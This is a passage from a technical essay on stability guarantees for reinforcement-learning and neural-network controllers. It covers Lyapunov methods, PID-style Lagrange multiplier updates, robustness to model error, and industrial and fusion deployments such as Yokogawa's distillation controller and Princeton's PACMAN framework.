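An agent can respect such a boundary by changing its policy only where a proof covers the change. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp et al., 2017) is an early example. Its method fits a statistical model of the plant, with error bars. For each candidate policy, it finds the largest sublevel set on which a given Lyapunov function decreases for every plant within the error bars. The agent explores only inside that set, and the new data shrink the error bars, so the set can grow. In simulation, the method improved a neural network policy for an inverted pendulum without letting the pendulum fall.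 The guarantee holds with high probability, provided the error bars are valid. Because the check covers a grid of states, the method suits only plants with few state variables.

*Stability-Preserving Online Adaptation of Neural Closed-loop Maps* instead limits the network's gain during updates. The networks that react only to surprises also suggest a simple special case. If the plant is linear, the model is exact and the learned part responds to a fixed number of recent surprises, its weights can safely change in any way as long as they stay bounded. This is because the surprises don't depend on the input, and the learned part's memory is too short for an update to start a growing oscillation.

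An engineer can also train a new policy offline, verify it and then install it. When the policy changes, the state must lie in the new policy's region of attraction, and successive changes must be far enough apart to avoid the growth in the two-matrix example.

### Critics as Lyapunov functions

*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) reports that the field has moved decisively since 2017 from methods that use a model of the plant to methods that don't. Lyapunov-based actor-critic algorithms are among the methods that don't use a model. They train the critic to be a positive function $L$ of the state and require the actor to make $L$ fall on average over recorded transitions.

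An average over recorded transitions is weak evidence for a claim about every state. If $L$ fell at all of 10,000 independently sampled states, we could say with 95% confidence that it fails to fall at fewer than about 0.03% of states drawn in the same way. Those few may still include an unwanted equilibrium where the plant stays forever. The next update also changes which states the plant visits, so the old sample no longer represents them. Kushwaha and Biron name these weaknesses, function approximation and shifting data, as the open problem for Lyapunov methods.

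Approximation error weakens even a condition that holds everywhere. If the true decrease is only

$$L(x_{k+1})\le(1-\alpha)L(x_k)+\varepsilon,$$

then $L$ is sure to settle only below $\varepsilon/\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.01$, that is a hundred times the error in a single step.

Proofs that cover the plant and the learner together do exist for simpler networks. Vu (2026), in *Fixed-Time Integral Reinforcement Learning for Unknown Nonlinear Systems via Inverse-Optimal Design*, considers plants $\dot x=f(x)+g(x)u$ with a known $g$ and an unknown $f$. The network for $f$ is a weighted sum of fixed basis functions, so its output is linear in the weights. The learner stores past data and keeps refitting them. If the stored data are informative about every weight, the squared weight error $V_f$ obeys

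$$\dot V_f\le-c_fV_f+\Delta_f,$$

where $\Delta_f$ comes from what the basis functions cannot represent. The term $-c_fV_f$ is the restoring pull that the gains in Rohrs and colleagues' example lacked. A second network of the same form learns the future cost. Vu proves that the state reaches a small neighbourhood of the target within a time that does not depend on where it started, though the approximation holds only on a bounded set of states. In a deep network the output is not linear in the weights, so this argument does not carry over.

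### Multipliers are integrators

Training itself can also be unstable, especially when it has to satisfy several constraints. For example, an engineer can minimise pump wear subject to a limit on the average error in each tank level, instead of adding both errors into one reward. If $J(\theta)$ is the quantity to minimise and $C(\theta)$ is the amount by which the policy exceeds one limit, the usual method minimises $J+\lambda C$. The *Lagrange multiplier* $\lambda$ is a penalty weight that rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy is below it.

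Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, observed that this makes the multiplier an integral controller. The weights are the plant's state, the multiplier is its input and the violation is the error. In continuous time,

$$\dot\theta=-\nabla J-\lambda\nabla C, \qquad \dot\lambda=\alpha C .$$

Differentiating the first equation gives $\ddot\theta=-(\nabla^2J+\lambda\nabla^2C)\dot\theta-\dot\lambda\nabla C$. Substituting the second leaves

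$$\ddot\theta+A\dot\theta+\alpha\,C\,\nabla C=0, \qquad A=\nabla^2J+\lambda\nabla^2C .$$

This is the equation of a damped oscillator. The last term pulls the weights towards the limit, and the curvature matrix $A$ provides the damping. Platt and Barr, whose work Stooke and colleagues build on, proved convergence when $A$ is positive definite, but oscillations last a long time when the curvature is weak. In a simulated robot task, the cost and the multiplier oscillated throughout training, a quarter of a cycle apart, as expected from a badly tuned integrator.

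The remedy is a proportional term. If $\lambda$ also responds to the present violation, then $\dot\lambda=\alpha C+\beta\dot C$. Since $\dot C=\nabla C^\top\dot\theta$, the same steps give

$$\ddot\theta+\big(A+\beta\,\nabla C\,\nabla C^\top\big)\dot\theta+\alpha\,C\,\nabla C=0 .$$

The new matrix is never negative, so it can only add damping, which it does in the direction that changes the violation. For example, suppose a single weight $\theta$ has $J=0.1\theta^2$ and the requirement $\theta=1$, with $\alpha=1$. Starting from rest at zero, the weight overshoots its target by 73% without the proportional term and by 9% with $\beta=1$.

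Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024), in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, smooth the error before applying the proportional gain, which is useful when each batch of data gives a noisy estimate:

$$\xi_t=\nu\,\xi_{t-1}+(1-\nu)\,e_t, \qquad \lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_0+\kappa_p\,\xi_t+\kappa_i\sum_{\tau=0}^{t}e_\tau .$$

This rule provably includes two popular momentum methods as special cases. On a classification problem with known optimal multipliers, it was the only method tested that found them, even after every competitor was tuned. All the methods classified the training data perfectly, so the failure of the other methods' multipliers to settle could not be detected from training accuracy.

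### Windup in a multiplier

*Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian* (Peng, Duan and colleagues, 2021) describes how accumulated error can keep a safety penalty too high long after a policy becomes safe. Suppose a policy must be safe in 99.9% of runs. The error is 0.999 minus the achieved probability, so it can be large and positive but never falls below −0.001. If an early policy is safe only half the time for 100 updates, the integral of the error reaches about 50. Even with a perfectly safe policy, the integral then takes about 50,000 updates to return to zero, and in the meantime the excessive penalty makes the policy far too cautious. The paper's method slows the integrator when the violation is large and stops it when the violation is very large, leaving the proportional term to act.

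Sohrabi and colleagues generally advise against resetting the multiplier to zero as soon as the policy satisfies the constraint, although this looks simpler, because a noisy estimate can indicate satisfaction by chance. Many optimal policies also lie exactly on the limit and need a positive multiplier to stay there.

In *BCPPO*, Hou, Chen and Rui (August 2026) apply clamping to a neural policy's multiplier, which must stay between 0 and 50. They prove that the integral cannot grow while the multiplier is at a bound and the error would push it further out, but they state that this does not prove convergence of the multiplier, the policy or the whole problem. Without clamping, the average cost of the worst runs was higher in all three test tasks. The clearest increase was from 0.414 to 0.668. With five training runs per setting, the results overlapped too much for them to claim significance.

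Their printed update has another weakness. It adds the proportional, integral and derivative terms to the previous multiplier instead of replacing it:

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\lambda_k+K_Pe_k+K_II_k+K_D(e_k-e_{k-1}),$$

before clipping. The multiplier therefore sums the errors through $K_P$ and sums them twice through $K_I$, and only $K_D$ acts as a proportional gain. Double integration adds delay. In the one-weight example, with their gains and in continuous time, training diverges if the curvature of $J$ is below 0.05, whereas a single integrator converges for any positive curvature.

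### What the convergence proofs cover

The strongest results are for convex problems. Centorrino, Hoteit and colleagues (2026), in *SPPID*, published in September, use a PID rule for equality constraints and a PI rule with anti-windup for inequalities. For an inequality $C\le0$, the rule is

$$\lambda=\max(0,\ \xi+k_pC), \qquad \dot\xi=k_i(\lambda-\xi) .$$

While the multiplier is positive, $\dot\xi=k_ik_pC$, which is ordinary integration. When the multiplier is zero, $\dot\xi=-k_i\xi$, so the integral state $\xi$ decays to zero instead of growing more negative while the constraint has slack. This is back-calculation with zero as the actuator limit.

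Centorrino and colleagues prove that every trajectory converges to the set of optimal solutions for any positive proportional and integral gains. The proof shows that a suitably weighted sum of the squared distances of the weights and multipliers from an optimum never rises. It requires a convex objective, convex inequalities, linear equalities and at least one point that strictly satisfies every inequality. It also treats training as continuous, so a real algorithm needs small enough steps. A derivative term for inequalities remains an open problem.

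One example shows what changes without convexity. The objective includes $-\tfrac12\theta^2$, which curves downwards, and the constraint is $2\theta=0$. The damping in the oscillator equation is then $-1$, so integral action alone diverges at every gain. A proportional gain of 1 adds $2^2=4$, which raises the damping to $+3$. This works because the negative curvature lies in the direction that the constraint controls.

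Much less has been proved for neural policies. Centorrino and colleagues give a local result for nonlinear equality constraints, but the regularity conditions behind such results normally require an isolated solution. A ReLU network has no isolated solutions, because doubling the weights into a neuron and halving those out of it leaves the policy unchanged. Stooke and colleagues cite convergence proofs for actor-critic methods that require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy, and they point out that the policy may then violate its limits for many updates. They leave a rigorous analysis of their own gains to later work.

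Even convergence would not rule out rare failures, because these constraints usually limit an average cost, which can hide such failures just as an average reward can. Nor would convergence of the multiplier show that the plant itself settles.

### Constraints that conflict

With several constraints, each multiplier integrates its own violation. The proof for convex problems allows any number of constraints but requires that some point satisfy them all, so it does not cover constraints that conflict. For example, if the weight must satisfy both $\theta\ge1$ and $\theta\le0$, with the same $J=0.1\theta^2$ as before, the two violations, $1-\theta$ and $\theta$, always add up to 1. Once both multipliers are positive, their sum grows at the constant rate $\alpha$ forever. The weight settles at 0.5, where it violates both limits equally, so the policy looks as if it has converged.

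The anti-windup rule of Centorrino and colleagues does not stop this growth, because it acts only when a multiplier reaches zero. An upper bound stops it but also changes the compromise. If both multipliers end at 50, their effects on the weight cancel and $J$ alone determines the weight. The weight then moves to 0, which satisfies the second requirement and violates the first completely. Unequal bounds would favour one requirement over the other.

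Constraints that almost conflict cause a milder version of the problem. In a convex problem with inequality constraints, suppose some point $\bar\theta$ satisfies every limit with a margin of at least $s$, and let $J^*$ be the best achievable value. The optimal multipliers minimise $J+\sum_i\lambda_iC_i$ at $J^*$, so $J^*\le J(\bar\theta)-s\sum_i\lambda_i$, and therefore

$$\sum_i\lambda_i\le\frac{J(\bar\theta)-J^*}{s} .$$

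As the common margin shrinks, this bound grows without limit, and the multipliers may have to integrate for a long time before they are large enough. If several multipliers rise together during training, an engineer cannot tell from that alone whether the limits conflict or can all be met, but only by a small margin. Finding one policy that meets all the limits, even one with a poor reward, would show that they do not conflict.

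## How much of a proof carries over to a real plant?

A stability proof applies to a set of equations that the real plant follows only roughly. The plant's sensors also measure only part of its state, and its valves and motors respond late. Some of these mismatches barely weaken the guarantee, but others remove it entirely.

### What a typical proof assumes

The one-neuron loop, $x_{k+1}=1.2x_k-\tanh x_k$, converges to zero from every start with $|x|<5.0$, provided that the model is exact, the controller measures the whole state, each action takes effect on time, the arithmetic is exact and the target does not move. The table shows what happens when each assumption fails on its own, except full state measurement, which needs a larger example.

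| Assumption | What happens instead | What remains of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model | Deviations grow by 25% a step without control, instead of 20% | Convergence to the target from within 4.0 of it |
| Exact model | An unmodelled push of up to 0.1 acts at every step | From within 4.5 of the target, the state ends up within 0.13 of it |
| Actions on time | Each action arrives two steps late | Nothing, because small errors oscillate and grow by 18% a step |
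| Exact arithmetic | The controller rounds its action to a multiple of 0.01 | The state ends up within 0.0063 of the target but keeps moving |
| Fixed target | The target moves to 3 | Recovery from at most 2 above the target |

The wrong growth factor in the first row has no effect when the deviation from the target is zero, so the loop still converges to the target, though from fewer starting points. The constant push in the second row still acts at the target, so it moves the resting point.

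Delay is the most severe of the five here, because a single step of it puts the linearised loop exactly at the edge of instability. Continuous-time proofs have a related weakness, since a digital controller holds each action until its next update. This is why the earlier example for Donti and colleagues' projection diverged at high gains.

Rounding errors of this size rarely matter much in themselves. Translation is a more practical concern, because engineers often verify a network before a tool translates it into code that fits the plant's computer, and then run the translated version. The proof applies to that version only if the difference between the two versions' outputs is bounded.

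In the last row, the actuator can push by at most 1. Holding the state at 3 uses 0.6 of that, which leaves less for corrections, and the controller still cannot bring back any state above 5. An operator who changes a set point therefore needs a proof that the new target has its own region of attraction and that the present state lies in it.

### Doyle's counterexample

By the 1970s, engineers had a standard way to compute the best controller for a linear plant with quadratic costs. If the controller measures every state and the plant has one input, this controller has guaranteed margins: the loop stays stable even if the actuator is only a little more than half as strong as in the model, or stronger by any factor. When some states have no sensor, the standard design applies the same rule to estimates from a Kalman filter, an observer tuned to the noise. That combination is also optimal, but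 nobody knew whether it guaranteed any margin until 1978, when John Doyle published a counterexample showing that it does not.

His plant has two states and one sensor:

$$\dot x_1=x_1+x_2+w,\qquad \dot x_2=x_2+u+w,\qquad y=x_1+v .$$

The optimal rule is $u=-f(\hat x_1+\hat x_2)$ with $f=2+\sqrt{4+q}$, which minimizes the accumulated value of $q(x_1+x_2)^2+u^2$. The filter corrects both estimates by $d\,(y-\hat x_1)$ with $d=2+\sqrt{4+\sigma}$, where $\sigma$ is the strength of the disturbance $w$ relative to the sensor noise $v$.

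Now let the real actuator deliver $m$ times the commanded input, while the filter still assumes $m=1$. The characteristic polynomial of the loop becomes

$$(s-1)^2\big(s^2+(d+f-2)s+df+1\big)+m\,df\,(2s-1).$$

Stability requires a positive constant term, which here is $1+(1-m)df$, so

$$m<1+\frac{1}{df}.$$

With $q=\sigma=60$, both $f$ and $d$ equal 10, and an actuator slightly more than 1% stronger than its model makes the loop unstable. Raising $q$ and $\sigma$ shrinks this margin towards zero. The weakness is not visible in the nominal loop, since at $m=1$ all four modes decay without oscillating. If the controller could measure both states, the same rule would keep the loop stable for every $m$ above 0.2.

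A learned policy that acts on estimates, camera images or a history of measurements can have the same weakness. A Lyapunov function for the policy with a fully measured state does not prove that the loop is stable when an estimator supplies the state. The proof has to include the estimation errors as extra states. For the four tanks, that would mean eight states instead of four, which is about the most that verifiers have handled so far.

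### Proofs that leave room for error

The usual repair is to prove the decrease with some margin to spare. Suppose the real next state lies within $\varepsilon$ of the model's prediction $g(x)$, and $V$ changes by at most $\ell$ per unit of distance. Then $V$ at the real next state is at most $V(g(x))+\ell\varepsilon$, so it still falls wherever

$$V(x)-V(g(x))>\ell\,\varepsilon .$$

In the one-neuron loop with $V=|x|$, the left side is $\tanh|x|-0.2|x|$. It exceeds 0.1 when $|x|$ is between 0.13 and 4.5, which gives the second row of the table. Its maximum is 0.61, so no certificate of any kind holds under a constant push larger than that. The method needs a trustworthy $\varepsilon$, and experiments can provide one only for the conditions tested.

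In *Data-driven Stability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems*, Zhang, Coulson and Xu (2026) use recorded data instead of a plant model. They assume the plant is linear, $x^+=Ax+Bu$, with unknown $A$ and $B$, the network is known, and the state is measured. With $n$ states and $m$ inputs, they record $n+m$ steps. If the recorded pairs of state and input are linearly independent, every other pair is a weighted combination of them, and by linearity its next state is the same combination of the recorded next states.

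Predicting the next state of the plant $x^+=1.2x+u$ from data alone requires two recorded steps. In this example, $(x,u)=(1,0)$ led to 1.2 and $(1.2,-1)$ led to 0.44. The pair $(2,-0.5)$ equals 1.4 times the first pair plus 0.5 times the second, so the same combination of the outcomes predicts its next state. The result is $1.4\times1.2+0.5\times0.44=1.9$, which is correct. The 1.2 in this sum is a recorded outcome, and the calculation doesn't use the plant's coefficient.

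Zhang, Coulson and Xu insert these combinations into the sector method described earlier, which encloses each neuron between two lines and searches for a quadratic $V$. The resulting matrix inequality is the same size as the one for a known plant. When the recorded data contain noise of limited total energy, many plants could have produced the data. A larger inequality then proves stability for all of those plants at once.

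In one test, a network trained by reinforcement learning balanced a simulated pendulum. Three recorded steps of 0.02 seconds were enough to certify a region of attraction with an area of 1.76, in units of angle times angular velocity. With noise, the area fell to 1.42, but the noise was very small. It was limited to about 0.0007 at any step, or 0.04 degrees for the angle.

The main restriction is that the plant must be linear, and their pendulum was a linearised one. Data from a running loop also pose a practical problem. Close to its target, a smooth network acts almost like a fixed linear rule $u=-Kx$, so each recorded input is just a multiple of the recorded state, which makes it impossible to separate the effect of the input from the plant's own motion. Zhang, Coulson and Xu note that closed-loop data may fail their independence condition, and they point to designed experiments on the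 plant without its controller. For an unstable plant, even a short experiment like this carries some risk.

Zenati and Aouf (2026), in *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Using the Keep-Close Approach*, ask for something different. They start from a reference loop that engineers already trust and bound how far the uncertain plant under the neural controller can stray from it. If $y$ is the real output, $\hat y$ the reference output, $\hat x$ the reference state and $d$ the external input, they look for the smallest $\sigma$ they can prove in

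$$\max_t\|y(t)-\hat y(t)\|<\sigma\,\sqrt{\|d\|_2^2+\|\hat x\|_2^2},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_2^2$ is a signal's total energy over time. To obtain it, they use the mean value theorem to replace the difference between two outputs of the network with a slope times the difference between its inputs. They then describe the slope and the plant's uncertainties by integral quadratic constraints, inequalities similar to the sector condition that can also represent time delays and unmodelled dynamics.

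This kind of bound limits the deviation during the transient, which a region of attraction does not. If the reference level stays 3 cm below a tank's brim and the actual level is proved to stay within 2 cm of it, the real tank does not overflow. The bound can also be computed for a trained network without changing the network. Zenati and Aouf apply the method to a one-link robot arm and to a lander descending through a simulated Martian atmosphere. The drawback for regulation is that the bound depends on the disturbance's total energy. A steady leak has infinite energy over an unlimited time, so the bound puts no finite limit on the deviation.

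### A policy that failed outside the simulator

To measure the effect of a poor model, Xu and Tran (2025), in *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, trained the same small network in two simulators to balance a pendulum on a cart. One used a detailed model of their laboratory rig, and the other used a linear model without friction or the motor's inertia. Training ended when the policy could keep the pendulum up for nearly 20 seconds.

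Both policies worked in simulation. The one trained on the linear model also balanced the detailed model, although the cart swung slightly past its permitted range. On the real rig, that policy failed in three runs out of five. In one the pendulum fell within 5 seconds, in another the cart left its range after about 4 seconds, and the third went well for 15 seconds before the cart drifted away. In the other two, the pendulum stayed up for more than 40 seconds, but the cart shook the whole time. The policy trained on the detailed model balanced the real pendulum and recovered from taps that tilted it by up to about 14 degrees, although it recovered more slowly from one side than from the other.

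Xu and Tran also simulated 80,979 starting states for 40 seconds each, counting a run as a success if the pendulum ended upright and the cart stayed in range.

| Policy trained on | Simulated plant | Successful starts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Linear model | 33% |
| Linear model | Detailed model | 20% |
| Detailed model | Detailed model | 57% |

A proof based on the linear model would have covered a region that is already more than a third smaller under the better model. Xu and Tran drew many of the samples near starting points that had already succeeded, so the percentages do not measure the regions' volumes.

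They suspect the missing friction on the cart. That can be only part of the explanation, because the policy balanced the detailed model, which includes this friction. The rest probably comes from effects that neither model includes. Xu and Tran list noise, delays and the limited speed of digital control, and a policy with small stability margins would be sensitive to all of them. Chance in training may also have contributed, since there was only one trained policy per model. Bøhn and colleagues' drone showed a milder difference between simulation and reality, keeping an offset in flight that simulation had not predicted.

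### Two valves on a distillation column

At a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, a column separates butadiene from substances with similar boiling points. Conventional controllers ran most of the process, but operators still adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes. They had to hold the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible, and rain or snow could upset the balance. In early 2022, a reinforcement learning controller from the automation company Yokogawa ran both valves for 35 days. Yokogawa (2022) reported that all the product met its specification and that operators basically only had to watch.

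The safety case rested on procedures. Engineers built a simulator of the plant, trained the policy in it, checked the policy's decisions against past and then live operating data, and asked veteran operators whether they agreed with them. In Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, Yoshiro Sakura of the plant's owner, ENEOS Materials, describes a six-month period in which operators reviewed each recommendation and typed in the ones they accepted. When the policy later acted on its own, fixed rules limited its actions, the existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could switch it off.

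Some operators needed time to trust the AI controller. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators phoned during the 35 days to ask if they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. The staff say the controller holds the level within 5% of its target, and they would like it to stay within 2%.

None of these accounts reports a stability proof, a region of attraction or a bound on model error. Yokogawa (2023) defines this type of controller as robust enough to handle new situations "to a certain extent". That phrase describes experience and gives no limit that an engineer could check.

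According to Sakura, the controller has run for more than four years without problems caused by the model, handled seasonal temperature swings of about 40°C, and cut steam use by about 40% compared with manual control. The vendor and the customer both benefit from favorable coverage, and Yokogawa sponsored it, but such a long record is hard to dismiss.

If failures arrive independently at a constant rate, 840 hours without a failure are compatible, at 95% confidence, with one every 280 hours, or about every 12 days. Four years without a failure are compatible, at the same confidence, with about one every 16 months. This estimate covers only conditions like those of the past four years. The engineers also replaced the policy with a revised version in April 2022, so the first 35 days of the record come from a different controller.

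In November 2026 the function became a standard part of CENTUM R7.02, the latest version of Yokogawa's plant control system (Yokogawa's Japanese-language release, 2026). Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), an automatically written news summary, adds that the policy runs in the same field controllers as the ordinary loops and that operators monitor it as they would a PID controller. Buyers get the software and its safeguards, but the four-year record does not carry over to another column, because a policy for that column needs its own simulator and trials.

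### What a fallback can guarantee

Supervision of this kind can be turned into a theorem, even when the network has no proof at all. Suppose a simple fallback controller has a Lyapunov function $V$, proved on the set where $V\le\rho$. Suppose also that no permitted action can raise $V$ faster than $c$ per second, and that noticing a problem and switching over takes $\tau$ seconds. If a supervisor switches as soon as $V$ reaches

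$$\rho-c\,\tau ,$$

the fallback always takes over in a state from which it recovers. Limits on the valves help because they reduce $c$. The argument needs a model for the fallback and for $c$, but the policy can be anything.

The arrangement at Yokkaichi is similar but lacks the proved parts. Conventional control had never managed the two valves, so the fallback is presumably a person. Operators used to correct the process every 15 minutes, and a plant that slow makes $c\tau$ small, so a human fallback is reasonable.

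A tokamak holds fusion plasma in a magnetic field, and disturbances in the plasma can grow within milliseconds, too fast for a person to respond. PACMAN, a framework developed at Princeton University and the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, lets machine-learning models control parts of the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (2025) describes its design, and Nuclear News' *PPPL develops framework for unifying tokamak ML control models* (2026) reports its publication in the journal *Nuclear Fusion*.

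Each cycle takes about 20 milliseconds and has four stages. The first collects measurements and checks them for faults, such as a temperature below zero or a reading that is too old. In the second, models estimate or predict the plasma's behaviour, and in the third, controllers compute commands. The last stage resolves conflicts between controllers and enforces strict hardware limits (gHale, 2026, *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion*). A model or controller doesn't run in a cycle if a measurement it needs is missing. Lower-level software can also reject a command, such as a request for too much heating power.

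The researchers tested the framework in five experiments. In one, a policy trained by reinforcement learning had complete control of the heating systems. In another, the controller adjusted the plasma's density and rotation to chosen targets. In a third, the controller predicted an instability called a tearing mode about 200 milliseconds ahead and avoided it. The other two concerned bursts at the plasma's edge and waves driven by fast particles.

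PACMAN's safeguards are checks and limits, and they do not include a stability proof. Its controllers may not exchange information, and designers must merge any that need to interact into one. This rule prevents some conflicts over commands and would let the controllers run in parallel, but they remain coupled because they all act on the same plasma. Two controllers that are each stable alone could still oscillate together through the plasma, and an output stage that checks each command against a hardware limit would let small oscillations pass.

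Andy Rothstein, one of the two graduate students who led the work, told gHale that DIII-D is primarily a research machine, where things sometimes go differently than expected. A failed run there mainly means a lost experiment, so using the controller in a power station would require stronger evidence.

### Agents without a plant model

A homeostatic agent, which earns reward for keeping its internal variables near their targets, usually has to learn how its body works. In a simulation, this doesn't necessarily prevent a proof, because the researcher who wrote the simulator knows the equations and could apply a verifier to the trained policy if the number of states is small.

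For a real body with unknown dynamics, very little can be proved, though not nothing. Let $h$ be the store of some nutrient, which the body uses up at a rate of at least $ch$, and let the agent take in at most $F$ per hour. Then

$$\dot h\le F-ch ,$$

so $h$ can never exceed the larger of its starting value and $F/c$, whatever the policy does. There is no matching lower bound, because an agent that stops eating runs out. Limits on the actions can therefore rule out an excess but not starvation, and the second needs a policy that reliably acts.

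Language models have been candidates for a control policy because they can read a description of the needs and choose an action without training on the plant. Roland Pihlakas and colleagues tested this in *BioBlue* (2025) with simple text-based tasks that run for many steps. In some tasks, the model has to keep one or two quantities near a target, where too much is as bad as too little. The models seemed to understand the tasks and often began well, and some runs succeeded to the end. In many others, the models later began increasing a quantity without limit or neglected one objective for the other, and they usually did not recover.

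These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do much better, but the pattern still matters for how to test them. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance at each step of a failure that it never corrects. About 10% of runs will have failed after 100 steps, which a short trial could easily miss, and 63% will have failed after 1,000 steps.

Stability is also hard to prove when the controller is a language model that rereads its whole history. Its input grows at every step, even after the regulated quantities stop changing, so the loop as a whole has no equilibrium for a Lyapunov function to describe. Giving the model only the latest measurements would remove this problem, but its output would still be partly random, and no verifier described here handles a network of that size.

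A language model can be useful without running inside the fast loop. In *Numbers Beat Words*, the model chose the gains of two PI controllers and was not used after that, which leaves an ordinary closed loop that engineers can analyse. A model could also choose set points, provided that a conventional controller has a proved region of attraction around each permitted set point and that the model switches to a new one only when the present state lies in its region. The guarantee would then cover stability at whichever permitted set points the model chooses, but the model could still choose a poor one.
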